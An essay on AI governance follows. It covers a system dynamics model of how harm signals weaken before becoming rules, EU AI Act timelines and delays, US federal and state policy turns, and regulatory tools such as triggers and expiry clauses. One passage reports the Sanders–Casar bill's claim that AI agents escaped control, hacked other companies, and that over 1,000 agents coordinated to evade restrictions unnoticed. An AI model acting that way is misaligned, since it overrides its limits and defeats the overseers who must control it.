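A system dynamics model of AI governance from June 2026, built to explore how people might bring about a pause in AI development, suggests almost the opposite worry, that the response to harm is likely to be too weak. In the model, advances in AI speed up further advances. They also cause harm, which leads to public anger and then to rules that slow development, while activists push this process along and industry resists it. Each step from harm to rule delays and weakens the signal, because some people never hear of the harm, some who hear of it do nothing, and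 some politicians ignore those who complain. If four steps each pass on 70% of the signal, only 24% gets through.

The modellers therefore want something in the chain to amplify the signal, such as a public that reacts more strongly than expected from what it knows about an incident, or politicians who do more than voters demand. They also favour transparency laws, which could shorten the delays.

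A smaller version of the model asks when limits can stop growth that feeds on itself. The simplest equations with the behaviour that the modellers report are:

dC/dt = aG and dL/dt = gG, where G = C − L

C is the capacity of AI, L is the strength of the limits on it, and G is the gap between them, C − L. Capacity grows at the rate aG and the limits tighten at the rate gG, so the gap changes at the rate (a − g)G. If g is smaller than a, capacity grows exponentially, however long the limits keep tightening. If g equals a, capacity grows at a constant pace, and if g is larger, it levels off.

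These equations assume that limits respond to today's gap. If limits respond instead to the gap as it was a time T ago, the reaction can also be too strong, as in the delay equation for the shower. The table assumes that capacity would double every 12 months without limits.

| Delay before limits respond | Strength of reaction that works (g as a multiple of a) |
|---|---|
| None | Anything above 1 |
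| 3 months | Between 1 and 8.4 |
| 6 months | Between 1 and 3.9 |
| 12 months | Between 1 and 1.7 |
| More than 17 months | None |

A reaction weaker than this range lets capacity outgrow the limits, while a stronger one makes restriction swing between too little and too much, with each swing larger than the last. With a three-month delay, the regulator can react much more strongly without causing these swings, so the modellers' advice is sound. With an 18-month delay, no strength of reaction works, and the regulator has to shorten the delay or take into account the limits it has already adopted.

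Regulators who amplify a weakened signal of harm are not necessarily overreacting. If only 24% of the signal gets through, quadrupling it restores it to about its full size. But nobody has measured how much of the signal is lost, and the modellers say their results depend on uncertain assumptions.

The equations also treat too much restriction and too little as equally bad. That is unreasonable if too little could mean losing control of AI permanently, while too much would delay progress by several years. Someone who believes this should accept rules that are much stricter than necessary to make it unlikely that the rules are too weak.

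### Europe's rules and their postponement

The AI Act shows how large a regulatory supply line can become.

| European rules | Published | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | July 2024 | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | July 2024 | August 2025 |
| Most remaining rules | July 2024 | August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for sexual images of children and for fake intimate images of real people | July 2026 | December 2026 |
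| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | July 2024 | December 2027, previously August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | July 2024 | August 2028, previously August 2027 |

The rules for high-risk systems depend partly on technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. They published one in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The first high-risk rules are due to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

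The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says the extra time should let companies prepare while the standards and guidelines are finished. The amendments also narrow the definition of a high-risk system, ease some duties for smaller companies and strengthen the Commission's AI Office. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force.

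*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the amendments mainly postponed them. Those who want strict rules object that people applying for jobs or loans must now wait longer for protection. The disputed rules have never applied, so there are no results yet to settle the disagreement.

This record fits the overshoot argument poorly. European legislators started early, and their first major revision mostly relaxed or delayed the rules. They did act late on sexual images. The new bans began to apply more than four years after the release of Stable Diffusion, although many countries already punished people who made or shared images of child abuse. A scandal before the high-risk rules apply would be a better test of stacking.

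### American changes of direction

The US government has changed direction several times without waiting for results. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. An attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed that July when Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a deal on it, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state rules that his administration considered too burdensome, according to Gizmodo.

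States have meanwhile passed laws and then softened some of them. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and in September 2025 signed the milder SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. In December 2025, New York's governor cut back the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Colorado adopted a law on high-risk AI in May 2024 but postponed it in August 2025, before it took effect.

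Federal proposals became stronger during 2026, though not uniformly. A draft by a House Republican and a House Democrat would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

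Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also thought AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. A change of party explains several of these turns more simply than a misjudged delay.

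The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and begun to review models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day.

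*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites recent acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. In one case, the sponsors say, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet and coordinated to get around their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also argue that companies have done little to honour their earlier promises to stop if their models outgrew their safeguards.

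Critics object to the reach of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that this definition would criminalise today's AI. The pause also has no end date, so delays in setting up the agency would prolong it. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

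The bill's strictness alone does not make it an overcorrection. A ban might be proportionate if superintelligent AI would probably escape human control for good, because waiting for the harm would leave no chance to respond. If the danger is small, the ban would sacrifice large benefits for little protection. The bill is not an example of stacking either, because Congress has no broad safety law for advanced AI whose effects it could be overlooking. Its sponsors are acting on a forecast supported by early incidents, as the theory of delays implies they should when harm is severe and hard to reverse. The dispute is over whether the forecast is right and whether the bill's definitions match it.

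### Triggers, reviews and expiry dates

A *preset trigger* commits a regulator to act when some measure crosses a threshold, which saves time arguing about whether to start. In Liu's warehouse example, a review would begin if the operating hours of autonomous systems rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu calls these thresholds illustrative and warns that companies may manipulate the data they report, so outsiders would need to verify it. Operating hours are a good measure because they show exposure immediately, whereas a trigger based only on confirmed harm would still have to wait for the latency and the detection lag.

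Ireland and New Zealand used preset levels for Covid-19 restrictions. *How the Stringency of the COVID-19 Restrictions Influences Motivation for Adherence* recommends such a scheme because it lets people anticipate and prepare for restrictions. Belgium had no such scheme, and its restrictions often took people by surprise. The recommendation concerns motivation and well-being, so it does not show that preset levels controlled infections better.

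A badly designed trigger can automate stacking. The legislature in the earlier example effectively had one, because it added a rule every January when cases exceeded 500. After the first rule, it should have waited about 27 months for the effect to show: 12 for compliance, 12 for latency and perhaps 3 for detection. It would have needed to act sooner if exposure kept growing quickly or someone discovered a worse harm.

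*Automatic adjustment* goes further by making a measure stronger or weaker as conditions change. Spending on unemployment insurance, for example, rises when people lose their jobs and falls when they find work, without a new vote. Liu proposes similar funds for workers whom automation displaces. But the formula has to track the right quantity. An American programme that extends unemployment benefits in hard-hit states generally required unemployment to be high and also well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so states risked losing the extra benefits even though the need for them depended on how many people were out of work, not on whether that number was growing. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare with the previous three years.

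Review dates can prevent both neglect and haste if they are late enough for data on harm to exist. Europe's first rules for high-risk AI apply from December 2027. If a harm takes 12 months to appear and another 3 months to detect, the earliest useful figures would arrive in about March 2029. An earlier review could check whether companies were complying, but not whether fewer people were being harmed.

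An *expiry clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress attached one to 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, but it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Expiry clauses make legislators decide whether to keep a law, but they do not ensure that legislators base the decision on evidence. A rule that expires after three years could also lapse just as a slow harm became measurable. The pause in the superintelligence bill would avoid this by ending when a condition is met instead of on a set date.

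Governments can also prepare before they restrict anything. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends avoiding overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers governments would need to respond. This shortens the delay in responding and so leaves more room for a firm reaction later. It would not help with a harm that became irreversible before anyone noticed it.

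None of these measures makes legislators account for rules that have passed but don't yet apply. A simple way to do that would be to require every new AI bill to include an estimate of how much harm will remain once existing laws have taken full effect. If a hiring system caused a scandal in Europe in early 2027, the estimate would show legislators that rules for such systems were already due to apply that December, and they could consider bringing the date forward before writing new ones.
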